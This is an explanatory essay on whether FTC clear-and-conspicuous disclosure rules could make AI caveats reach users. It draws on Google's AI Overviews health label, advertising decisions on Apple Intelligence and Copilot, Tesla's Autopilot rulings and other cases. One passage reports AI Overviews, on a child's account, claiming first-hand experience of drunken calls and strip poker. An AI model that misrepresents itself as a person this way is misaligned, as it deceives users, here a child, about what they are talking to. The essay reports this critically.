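# Clear-and-conspicuous disclosure rules and AI warnings: can placement make caveats reach users?

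## Caveats in AI products and what it takes for one to reach a user

Companies attach caveats to their AI products, statements that limit what users should expect of the product or do with it. The most familiar is some version of "AI can make mistakes." Advertising law in the United States has dealt for decades with the similar problem of conditions that change an offer but appear in small print. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, expects such conditions to be clear and conspicuous, meaning difficult to miss, easy for ordinary consumers to understand, and close to the offer they qualify. Whether rules on placement and prominence could also help AI caveats reach users depends on where those caveats appear now and what has to happen before one affects a decision.

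### The health label on Google's AI Overviews

An AI Overview is a summary that a language model writes from several web pages and Google places above the ordinary search results. By mid-2025 the feature had more than two billion monthly users (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*).

In February 2026, Gregory's Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that Google included no disclaimer when users first received medical advice. According to the Irish Examiner's reprint, users had to click "Show more" and go to the end of the longer answer to find a label in smaller, lighter type. The label limited the answer to informational purposes, referred users to a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and added that AI responses may include mistakes.

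Google did not deny any of this, but its spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Overviews fail to encourage people to seek professional advice. The spokesperson said that the summaries carry "a clear disclaimer" and also frequently mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". An earlier audit gives some reason to doubt that they do so frequently. Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 real search queries about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguard cues in 11% of the Overviews. But many questions about babies don't call for a doctor, so the low figure does not by itself show that Overviews omit this advice when it is appropriate. The audit also covers only one field of health.

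The display has kept changing. After earlier Guardian reporting, Google had already removed Overviews for some medical searches, including two about the normal range for liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews...* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reports that on August 28, 2026 Google confirmed to a trade site that some Overviews now expand without a click on "Show more". If the health label still comes at the end of the text, users who get an expanded answer no longer have to click to reach it, but they do have to scroll past much more text. Google has also tested the line "Check important info" with a more prominent link to an explanation, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Tests Check Important Info Disclaimer*.

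Even the general notice, "AI can make mistakes", was sometimes missing when testers used Google between May 19 and July 1, 2026, with accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Google generally included it, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a risk assessment by a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. The assessment does not report how often the notice was missing.

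### Four kinds of caveat

Caveats differ in what they are about, and the subject of a caveat tends to decide where a company puts it.

A limitation statement describes what the system does badly. An example is the last sentence of Google's health label, "AI responses may include mistakes". Limitation statements usually appear under the answer or under the box where the user types. Companies also put them on help pages, sometimes in stronger words. Further down Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, the label's "may" is replaced by a stronger statement, "AI Overviews can and will make mistakes." Someone who only searches never sees that sentence.

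A capability warning describes what a system can do that could cause harm. It matters most for agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, such as by buying things or changing files. It usually appears in a permission prompt, a dialog that holds the agent back until the user approves. For instance, a coding agent may ask before it runs a command that would delete a folder. Warnings about broader abilities, such as a model's skill at finding security flaws, appear more often in system cards, the technical documents that developers publish with a new model. The permission prompt is much better timed, because it appears when the user is making the decision and the user cannot continue without answering it.

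Conditions of use limit who may use a product, or for what purpose. Most of them are in the terms of service, where companies set minimum ages and rule out certain uses. The opening of Google's health label, "This is for informational purposes only", is a condition of use that appears in the product itself. A company can also enforce a condition instead of stating it. Common Sense Media points out that parents must switch on Gemini, Google's separate chatbot, for a child under 13, whereas nobody can switch off the AI features in Search.

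An identity notice tells users that they are talking to an AI. In a search engine, the nearest equivalent is the heading "AI Overview" above the summary. *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that on October 20, 2026 this heading was missing from some desktop results about films and shows but still present on mobile. Schwartz suspected a bug. In a conversation, the system's replies can also give the notice or contradict it. Across roughly 500 prompts about romance, loneliness and dependence, Common Sense Media found that both AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, made clear that they were AI. But when the 11-year-old's account proposed a game of "Never Have I Ever", AI Overviews gave answers claiming first-hand experience of drunken phone calls and strip poker. AI Mode, given the same game, explained that an AI has no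 such experiences.

### Disclosure, warning and disclaimer

News coverage calls Google's whole health label a disclaimer, but its three sentences serve different purposes. A company uses a disclosure to state a fact (AI responses may include mistakes), a warning to urge care (consult a professional), and a disclaimer to refuse responsibility. The phrase "for informational purposes only" comes closest to a disclaimer, because it lets Google maintain that it never offered medical advice. These purposes are separate from the four kinds of caveat. For example, the fact that a chatbot makes mistakes can appear as a disclosure on a help page, a warning to check a dose with a pharmacist, or a disclaimer in the terms of service that excludes liability for errors.

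A warning fails if nobody reads it, but an unread disclaimer may still be useful to the company because it is also written for courts.

Courts do not always accept the argument that users could check AI output themselves. On May 28, 2026 (the date given in Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews that had falsely tied two publishers to scams. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google argued that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI output blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally free whoever made it from liability. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the rejected defense as a disclaimer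 that told users to verify the answer. The Decoder instead describes an argument about what users already knew, and quotes the court's finding that the Overview contained no reference to "unreliable content". If The Decoder's account is right, the case does not show what difference a prominent warning beside the false claim would have made. The ruling is not final, and it applies German law.

Researchers who count caveats also have to choose between these meanings. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor did not count. By that measure, the share of answers with a disclaimer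 fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

The drop is steep, but the 2022 figure rests on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was inconsistent: it included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Sharma and colleagues also used the programming interface rather than the companies' apps, so their count covers only the text the models wrote and excludes any fixed notice a company prints under its chat box. Because caveats have largely disappeared from the answers, the fixed notice and its placement matter more than they did in 2022.

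### From the screen to the decision

For a caveat to reach a user, the product has to show it, and the user has to notice it, understand it, believe it and take it into account in the decision it concerns.

The February display of AI Overviews never showed the health label to many users, because anyone who read only the short summary left before reaching it. Sonali Sharma, lead author on the study of model answers, told the Guardian that an immediate summary reassures people and discourages them from scrolling on or clicking "Show more". If she is right, the layout was most likely to hide the label from people inclined to trust the answer.

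The critics in the Guardian's report focused on whether users notice a caveat, which depends on its size, contrast and position. Tom Bishop, head of patient information at the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan, wanted the disclaimer "right at the top", ideally in the same type size as everything else.

Understanding depends on the wording and the reader. Common Sense Media found that neither of Google's features adapted its vocabulary or the length of its answers to a child's age. It pointed out that a caveat protects only a child who can find and understand it. Adults will understand "AI responses may include mistakes", but the sentence leaves out how often mistakes occur and what they look like.

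Belief is harder to assess. A user can believe that AI makes mistakes and still trust the answer on the screen, particularly when right and wrong answers come in the same confident format, as Common Sense Media found they did. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher in human-computer interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Guardian that disclaimers disrupt automatic trust and prompt people to engage more critically. Experiments have since tested versions of this prediction about behavior.

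A user who checks an AI answer, finds it sound and follows it has still acted on the caveat. But checking can be hard. Google's help page advises users to click the supporting links and to ask several versions of their question. Yet an analysis by the startup Oumi for the New York Times, cited by The Decoder, found that the linked sources did not back up 56% of the correct answers in AI Overviews. And when Common Sense Media repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeats produced materially different answers, with nothing to show which was better. *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google was testing a layout that moves the source icons from the top of the Overview to the very bottom, where a user who wants to heed the warning would have to search for them.

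Nobody outside the companies can measure how many users pass each of these steps for health answers. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform and no independent researcher can measure the consequences. The table below uses invented rates to show how the steps combine. Each rate applies only to users who passed the previous step, so the 0.8 for "understood" means that 80% of those who noticed the caveat understood it.

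| Step | Invented rate | Share of all users remaining | Share remaining if the rate for "noticed" is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 0.9 | 90% | 90% |
| Noticed | 0.5 | 45% | 86% |
| Understood | 0.8 | 36% | 68% |
| Believed | 0.7 | 25% | 48% |
| Acted on | 0.5 | 13% | 24% |

Although each of the five rates is at least 0.5, only about 13% of users act on the caveat (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.126). A better position that raises "noticed" from 0.5 to 0.95 nearly doubles the result, to about 24%. If the caveat is hidden and only 30% of users click through to it, about 4% act on it, assuming the other rates stay the same.

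Placement mainly affects the first two steps, which limits what it can achieve. If a rule made every company show its caveat and every user notice it, the share of users who act on it would still be only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%. To get beyond that, a company would have to change the wording, give people more reason to believe the caveat, or make it easier to act on. In this example, raising "acted on" from 0.5 to 0.95 has exactly the same effect as the same improvement in "noticed", and the two together bring the total to about 45%.

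The calculation also slightly favors placement, because it assumes that the later rates stay the same when more people notice the caveat. Those rates may fall, since the users who noticed a small gray label unprompted were probably the careful ones, and those who see it only because it has moved to the top may care less. If only one in five of these additional users who understand and believe the caveat acts on it, instead of one in two, the better position raises the total from 13% to about 17%, rather than 24%.

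## What the FTC means by clear, conspicuous and at the outset

One of the FTC's most specific statements about where to state an offer's conditions is in its 1971 guide to the word "free" (16 CFR Part 251, 2005), which covers gifts that depend on a purchase and similar promotions, such as "2-for-1 Sale". Later FTC texts apply the same idea to websites, phones and other kinds of claims. In 2025 an industry body used that idea to judge advertisements for AI.

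### The guide on "free"

Under paragraph (c) of the guide, an advertiser who calls something free should disclose every term, condition and obligation that determines whether the customer receives and keeps the item. Keeping the item matters too because some offers, such as a trial that turns into a paid subscription, are free only at first.

The conditions should appear "clearly and conspicuously at the outset of the offer" and leave "no reasonable probability that the terms of the offer might be misunderstood". This strict test depends on what readers are likely to misunderstand, so an advertiser who prints every condition in large type can still fail it with confusing wording.

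The FTC explains "at the outset" as "in close conjunction with the offer", so conditions must appear near the offer, even if that is halfway down a page. The very common practice of putting conditions in a footnote, marked by an asterisk or other symbol beside the offer, does not count as disclosure at the outset. Larger type would not change this, because the FTC objects to the footnote's position.

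One exception covers the main panel of a label or package. The front of a cereal box may mention that a free offer exists and leave the terms for another panel, on four conditions. The notice must not itself be an offer or name the free item, it must give the terms' location on the package, the customer must be able to read the terms without buying anything or taking a similar step, and nothing else about the notice or the offer may be deceptive. "Free offer, see back panel" would pass if a shopper could turn the box over in the store and read the terms. "Free toy robot, see back panel" would fail because it names the item. Terms printed inside the box would also fail, because the shopper would have to buy the cereal to read them.

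### Its legal force and its origin

The guide interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices, and is not a binding rule. According to *.com Disclosures* (2013), the FTC staff's guidance on online advertising, guides "do not have the force and effect of law", although the FTC may sue a company that ignores one. The FTC would then have to show that the advertisement itself broke Section 5. To prove deception, it would have to show that the advertisement was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something important to their decision to buy or use the product. Using an asterisk is not illegal in itself, but advertisers know in advance that the FTC will not accept one as disclosure at the outset.

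The guide's approach goes back to a dispute over book clubs, which gave new members "free" books if they agreed to buy others. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *Book-of-the-month Club, Inc. et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953), the FTC wrote to the Book-of-the-Month Club in 1947 that a preliminary investigation had found the club's terms set out "clearly and conspicuously". The FTC then adopted a stricter view, under which an item with conditions attached was not free, and ordered the club to stop using the word "free". The court upheld that order in February 1953.

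The FTC abandoned the stricter view seven months later. In *In the Matter of Walter J. Black, Inc* (1953), it dismissed a complaint against a publisher whose customers had to join a book club and buy at least four books a year to get the free ones. Justice Harlan, dissenting from a 1965 Supreme Court decision about a "free" second can of paint, called the old definition "commercially unrealistic" (the dissent is reproduced on FindLaw). The new policy, as he described it, let sellers call an item free even if the customer had to buy something else. Sellers could use the word even though it was not literally accurate, as long as they made the conditions plain.

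The guide of November 1971 continues that policy and is still in force. A mid-2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations lists it as Part 251, and the FTC repeats the "at the outset" sentence in a short summary on its website. Under a parallel guide, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bargain offers based upon the purchase of other merchandise*, sellers should also make all terms clear at the outset, but that guide lacks the sentence about footnotes. The FTC could withdraw either guide, since it reviews all its regulations and guides in rotation and has withdrawn old guidance before. In September 2026 it rescinded a 2021 policy statement on health apps as "obsolete", according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026).

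### The 2013 guidance for screens

FTC staff first adapted these principles to the internet in 2000 and rewrote the guidance in March 2013. The test for a clear and conspicuous disclosure is whether consumers actually receive the information. The size and position of the text affect this, but the guidance offers no formula. If a significant proportion of reasonable consumers do not notice or understand a necessary disclosure, the advertiser should improve it. This standard covers the first three of the five steps from the screen to the decision, ending with understanding. The guidance doesn't require evidence that consumers act on what they understand.

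FTC staff prefer that advertisers, when practical, build the limit into the claim instead of disclosing it separately. A jeweler does this by writing "imitation" directly before "pearl", so anyone who reads the claim also reads the limit.

If a separate disclosure is necessary, it should be as close as possible to the claim, ideally on the same screen. FTC staff discourage layouts in which people must scroll to find it, and they don't consider a scroll bar a sufficient cue. A company that cannot avoid scrolling should give a specific cue, such as "see below for important information on restocking fees", because "details below" is too vague. Blank space above a disclosure can also hide it, because readers assume the page has ended.

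Advertisers can put long or complicated details behind a link, but not anything integral to the claim, especially a basic cost or a serious health or safety risk. In one of the staff's mock advertisements, for a picnic cooler called the Frost-a-tron, a link labeled "Important Health Information" leads to a warning that the cooler may not keep food cold enough to stop bacteria growing in temperatures above 80°F. The label is prominent and accurate, but the staff object because a cooler's performance in the heat is central to why people buy it. They want the warning immediately beside the claim.

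Link labels such as "more information", "details" and "terms and conditions" are likely to be inadequate even for less important matters. Advertisers can measure whether a link works by how many people click on it. If few do, FTC staff expect the company to convey the information another way. AI companies could collect the same evidence about a caveat behind a link or a "Show more" button.

Prominence depends on size, color and surroundings. A disclosure at least as large as the claim is more likely to work, and one that blends into the background is likely to fail. Necessary disclosures should not be in the terms of use, and a customer's click on "I agree" does not make them conspicuous. This is awkward for AI companies, which put most of their conditions of use in their terms of service. A contract may still bind the user to such a condition, but an advertisement that would mislead people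 without the condition remains misleading if the condition appears only in the contract.

The same requirements apply to advertisements on small screens. In another mock advertisement, for home security cameras, the price is in the center of the page and the monthly fee is in the left column. A customer on a phone would probably zoom in on the center and never see the fee. If a disclosure cannot fit, the staff advise changing the claim so that it no longer needs one, or else not running the advertisement on that platform.

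In June 2022 the FTC asked for public comments on updating its 2013 guidance, partly because some companies were citing the guidance to "justify practices that mislead consumers online", according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Modernizing Its Digital Deception Guidance* (2022). Some had claimed, for example, that they could avoid liability by putting required disclosures behind links. The FTC does not appear to have issued a replacement since.

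### The 2023 definition

The FTC tightened the wording in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which cover matters such as paid posts by influencers. Under section 255.0(f), a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. In an interactive medium such as a website or social media, it should also be unavoidable. Nothing else in the communication should contradict or weaken it.

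In 2013 "unavoidable" was one factor among several, and FTC staff still described acceptable ways to use links and scrolling. The newer definition leaves much less room for either. In one of its examples, readers see an influencer's endorsement immediately but see the disclosure of payment only if they click "more". The FTC considers that disclosure avoidable, and so not clear and conspicuous.

Google's AI Overviews had the same layout in February 2026, with the health answer visible and the label behind "Show more". This suggests that the label would fail the FTC's definition if it were held to it. But the definition applies only to the endorsement guides, and an Overview is not an endorsement, so the example does not settle whether Google broke the law.

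The definition also requires a spoken disclosure for a spoken claim, at a volume and speed that ordinary consumers can follow. A claim made both visually and aloud needs the disclosure in both forms. A voice assistant that advertised a service aloud could not rely on text in the accompanying app for its disclosure.

"Ordinary consumers" can mean the particular group an advertisement targets. When an advertisement targets older people, the FTC judges the disclosure from their perspective, including those with weaker sight, hearing or cognition. It would reject an English disclosure in an advertisement aimed at people who cannot read English, and a disclosure that is clear on a computer but not on a phone.

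### Two AI advertisements from 2025

According to Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), few consumer class actions have dealt with exaggerated claims about AI, as both sides in one against Apple have pointed out, but the National Advertising Division has decided many cases. The advertising industry set up the division in 1971 to regulate itself. Its decisions are not legally binding, but advertisers often comply, according to MacRumors' *Apple Complies With Recommendation to Remove 'Available Now' From Apple Intelligence Page* (2025).

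The National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025) is about Apple's web page for a set of AI features it announced in June 2024. The iPhone 16 went on sale that September without them. Apple released them in stages from late October, but an improved version of its voice assistant, Siri, was still missing when the division closed the case in April 2025. The division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), issued that May, is about an AI assistant that Microsoft sells to businesses as an add-on to programs such as Word and PowerPoint. The table lists the main claims and what happened to their disclosures.

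| Claim | Disclosure | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: "Available Now", above descriptions of notifications, image tools and ChatGPT | "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months" | Small text at the bottom of the page, with a footnote mark near the claims | Inadequate; Apple should not suggest that features are available when they are not |
| Apple: new Siri abilities, original page | The same sentence | The same place | Apple rewrote it during the inquiry |
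| Apple: new Siri abilities, revised page | The feature is "in development and will be available with a future software update" | Bold text under each claim | Adequate |
| Microsoft: Copilot can summarize "large amounts of data" | Limits of 80,000 words for a summary and 3,000 for a rewrite | Support pages with no link from the claims | Not clear or conspicuous, but no change recommended |
| Microsoft: Copilot works "seamlessly across all your data" | None identified for Business Chat, the chatbot version | None | Microsoft should clearly and conspicuously disclose material limits on Business Chat |

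Apple also argued that its press releases and a support page told consumers which features had arrived. The National Advertising Division, the industry's own body, answered that these were on separate pages, with no link from the claims. Twelve years after the FTC issued its 2013 guidance, the Division still cited it for the requirement that a disclosure be close to the claim and easy to read.

The division also found that Apple's disclosures contradicted the "Available Now" banner. It held that when a service is "less available than available", the limit must be part of the main claim, so moving the footnote to a better place might not have been enough.

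Before the Siri disclosure passed, Apple moved it, put it in bold, repeated it under each claim and made it refer to the particular feature instead of "some features". The decision doesn't show which of these changes was enough. The division had no consumer survey and judged the page by its own expertise, so its approval isn't evidence that customers noticed the new disclosure.

The correction also came late. MacRumors established from archived copies of the page that Apple removed "available now" on March 31, 2025, after the holiday shopping season. Apple released the last of the disputed features other than Siri the same day. It said it disagreed with the findings about features that were now available but would follow the recommendations.

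A badly placed disclosure matters only if the information is material. Microsoft's support pages plainly failed the standard for disclosing Copilot's file limits, but the company submitted records showing very few customer complaints and very few failed or shortened responses over a typical work week. The National Advertising Division accepted that the limits did not affect how people used Copilot. This is reasonable for a limit that few users meet, but users who had already learned about a limit may have stopped trying long files, and a count of failures would not include them.

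Business Chat, by contrast, could produce only text, so a user who wanted a Word document or slides had to copy the text into another program by hand. Microsoft used the name "Copilot" for all versions and described the product with words like "seamlessly". Microsoft's limited customer feedback showed no confusion between the versions, but the division concluded that consumers would not necessarily understand the difference.

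Microsoft also argued that business customers typically spend about nine months in the sales process and can ask an account manager about any limit. The division replied that the sales process cannot correct a misleading claim that draws customers into it. This is close to the reasoning behind "at the outset", since a later explanation comes after the claim has had its effect.

The decision also suggests that the wording of a claim can be too subtle to convey its limits. Microsoft advertised that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" after successively longer periods of use. The figures came from a survey of 885 users about their own impressions. Microsoft relied on the word "say" to convey that, but the division thought the exact percentages and periods still made the claim look objective. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose the basis for it. Microsoft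 disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing but agreed to follow the recommendations.

### A worked example: "Free AI tax helper*"

Suppose a company's website has the headline "Free AI tax helper*" and a "Start now" button. The footnote at the bottom of the page reads, "*For simple federal returns. State returns $39. Renews at $12 a month after 30 days. AI can make mistakes."

Paragraph (c) covers the conditions for receiving and keeping the free item. These include the limit to "simple federal returns," which determines who can use the helper for free, and the monthly charge, which determines whether a customer can keep it without paying. The price of a state return is a condition only if customers have to buy one to use the helper. Even if they don't, under the 2013 guidance the company should disclose a significant extra fee beside the price claim when customers would not expect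 it.

The footnote fails the requirement of close conjunction with the offer. The guide explicitly rules out this arrangement, so the company cannot make it comply by enlarging the type or adding a second asterisk.

Moving the same words up beside the headline would fix their position but leave their meaning unclear. Someone with a salary and a little freelance income may well think their return is simple. If the company means that wages must be the customer's only income, "simple" is reasonably likely to be misunderstood. "Renews" is also weak because it omits that customers must cancel to avoid the charge.

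The package exception doesn't apply because a web page has no package panel, and the headline would fail the conditions anyway because it names the free item. Showing the full terms only after a customer created an account would also be a problem, because the customer would have to take a step much like a purchase to read them.

Under the guide, an offer that would be deceptive with "free" is still deceptive with a substitute such as "gift", "bonus" or "given without charge". An item also isn't free in the guide's sense if the company covers its cost by raising the price of something the customer must buy to get it. For example, the helper would not be free if it came with a state return and the company raised the price of that return from $39 to $59 to pay for it.

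A version that includes the conditions could read: "AI tax helper for people with only wage income. Free for 30 days, then $12 a month until you cancel. State return $39 extra." It has 24 words instead of the original four and is less attractive. To meet the 2023 definition, the company would also have to make all three sentences visible on a phone before the customer reaches the button. If a small banner has no room for them, the company can drop "free", advertise an "AI tax helper", and put the prices on the sign-up page.

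The rewritten advertisement leaves out "AI can make mistakes", which paragraph (c) doesn't require because the chance of an error is not a condition for receiving or keeping the helper. The company could leave that sentence in the footnote, or delete it, and still comply with paragraph (c). Any duty to state it would have to come from Section 5's general ban on deception, and would depend on what the rest of the advertisement led people to expect about the helper's accuracy.

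## When a caveat changes what a claim means and when it only contradicts it

Whether the tax helper's company has to mention mistakes depends on the net impression of its advertisement, which is what a reasonable consumer takes from the whole ad, including the fine print. Better placement can fix a caveat that leaves a false impression because nobody sees it, but not one that fails because it contradicts the claim it accompanies.

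### Judging the whole advertisement

The FTC (1983) explained in its *Policy Statement on Deception* that it tests for deception by looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", quoting a 1963 court decision. It later made explicit in the Federal Register (2016) that an advertisement's format counts too.

Two parts of the test make it hard for a caveat to correct a misleading claim. If a claim has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A practice is also deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so a caveat that most readers understand may not be enough. The FTC does not count foolish readings, so a bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in the United States even though a few people might think it comes from Denmark.

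How prominent a caveat has to be depends on how much it changes the claim. The microwave maker Litton advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed two facts in fine print. The FTC accepted the first, that the technicians serviced Litton and one other brand, as a qualification "of only limited relevance". It found fine print inadequate for the second, that only agencies authorized by Litton had taken part, because the headline had misdescribed who was surveyed. But in a case about a contest, the body of the advertisement did correct a possibly misleading headline, since nobody could enter without reading it.

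The Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (2006) shows that accurate fine print may achieve little. Between January 1999 and mid-2000, four related companies mailed about 4.4 million offers of internet access. Each came with a check, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. The companies stated in small print on the back that anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay a monthly fee. At least 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one, and the companies added $19.95 or $29.95 a month to their phone bills, but fewer than 1% of these customers ever logged on.

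The federal appeals court held that the mailing was misleading despite its truthful small print, because it looked like a refund or rebate. The defendants pointed to a survey in which 87.9% of 256 participants who read the back understood what cashing the check meant. The court answered that the survey showed only that people could understand the notice once someone had drawn their attention to it, and did not test whether they would have noticed it on their own. An AI company that tests the wording of a caveat on people it has asked to read it would have the same gap in its evidence.

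Cyberspace.com's fine-print disclosure could have worked in a more prominent place. A line on the front of the check reading "Cashing this signs you up for internet service at $19.95 a month" would have changed what most recipients thought the check was.

### Narrowing a claim and denying it

A caveat narrows a claim if it excludes some of the situations the claim covers and the claim is true in the rest. It contradicts the claim if the caveat says the claim is false in the situations consumers take it to be about, which leaves no part of the claim true.

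Joining a claim and its caveat into one sentence usually shows whether the caveat changes the claim's meaning or only contradicts it. "Free returns within 30 days" is a true and useful offer. But if the caveat to "free returns" is "customers pay the postage", readers have to decide which half to believe. Those who believe the headline are misled, and it is hard to call them unreasonable. Larger type may lead more people to believe the caveat, but the company would then be running a headline that it expects customers to disregard.

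According to the FTC staff's 2013 guidance, a disclosure can limit a claim but cannot cure a false one, and an advertiser has to change any material claim that the disclosure contradicts. The 2023 endorsement guides address the same conflict in a clause against contradicting a disclosure.

In an early example, Listerine's maker included pro forma statements that the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds. The FTC held that the statements did not correct the false message that Listerine prevents colds.

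It isn't always obvious whether a caveat changes a claim's meaning or only contradicts it. The FTC decided that no qualifying words could make the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" acceptable for a lender's loan, but a federal appeals court reversed that part of the decision in 1976. "Refund" and "loan" seem incompatible, but so do the two words in the FTC staff's model phrase, "imitation pearl". Readers take that phrase as a single description, so a jeweler who uses it is no longer qualifying a claim about pearls but making a different claim.

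"AI can make mistakes" slightly lowers confidence in every answer without excluding any particular answer from the claim, so it does not fit either description well. It contradicts "Error-free returns, guaranteed" but is compatible with "Get help with your taxes", although it adds little information there.

### Tesla's names and Tesla's warnings

Tesla sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". These features need the driver's constant attention, but Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In June 2022 the website also stated that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous".

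California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla's licenses. *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022) alleged that the disclaimer "contradicts" the names and claims, is itself misleading, and "does not cure the violation". A judge had not yet heard the evidence.

Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that, at a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers relied on the company's numerous disclosures about supervision. They also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates. With this second argument, they tried to present the disclosures as limiting the claim rather than contradicting it. If the name describes the future, a statement that the driver must supervise for now only clarifies when the claim applies. The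 administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, declined to dismiss the case.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found in a proposed decision on November 20 that both names were misleading and violated state law. The California DMV adopted those findings on December 16, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, an article from a trade site very critical of Tesla's marketing, quotes the judge as calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". But the judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous, and placed it in an unlawful tradition of deliberate ambiguity. Tesla had long maintained that the word referred to aircraft systems, which still need a pilot. A caveat could in principle have told buyers that Tesla meant this, so the supervision warnings had a better chance of working with "Autopilot"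 than with "Full Self-Driving", but they did not make either name acceptable to the judge. The judge also rejected the argument that the "no action required" sentence was about the future, because Tesla had written it in the present tense.

The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The California DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would keep its licenses. Tesla had earlier changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the DMV accepted.

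So the agency accepted in the name roughly the same information it had rejected in a disclaimer. "(Supervised)" works like "imitation" because anyone who reads the new name also reads the qualifier. It fits less well, though, because "full" and "supervised" are still in tension, and the DMV cited no test of how buyers understand the combination.

Tesla complied and also sued. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company argues that the DMV presented no evidence of actual confusion and that nobody can buy or use the features without encountering the warnings. If the second point is right, buyers notice the warnings, but that doesn't rebut a finding that the name was false, because a buyer who has read both the name and the warnings still has to decide which to believe.

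Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. If so, most buyers understood them, perhaps because of the warnings. Under the FTC's test, a third would still be a significant minority, and the FTC would not have to prove actual confusion. But the DMV brought its case under California law, and the court hearing Tesla's suit may require more than the FTC's test does.

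A regulator can act on what a company published, but customers who sue as a class may also have to show what each of them read. On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that had allowed class actions in California over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court saw no proof that all the class members had read the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports. The drivers have asked the full court to review the decision, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

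### Copilot, for work and for entertainment

In 2026, news reports pointed out that Microsoft described Copilot in its terms of use as being for entertainment. Yet Microsoft also sells Copilot to businesses for office work.

The phrase "for entertainment" already fails on placement because it appears only in the terms of use. But suppose Microsoft moved it to the top of its sales page, beside the claim that Copilot can summarize large amounts of data. A manager choosing office software would probably either ignore it as a legal formality or be unsure what the subscription was for. Either way, the manager would have no better idea of which tasks Copilot does badly.

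Microsoft could reply that one name covers several products. If the terms apply only to the free consumer chatbot and a separate contract covers the business version, the "entertainment" phrase could narrow what the name refers to instead of contradicting the sales claims. This would work only if customers could tell the versions apart, which the National Advertising Division had already doubted in its Copilot decision. Even for the consumer version, "entertainment" poorly describes a product that people use to draft letters and look things up. A narrower caveat, such as a limit on the length of documents it can summarize reliably, would be useful to both consumers and business customers.

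### Two wrong answers, two outcomes

Tesla and Microsoft wrote their claims in advance, but a chatbot composes its answers during the conversation. Two cases about false answers show how much the effect of a correction or warning can vary.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that correctly stated that the discount was not available after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards and was refused. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for the difference in fares.

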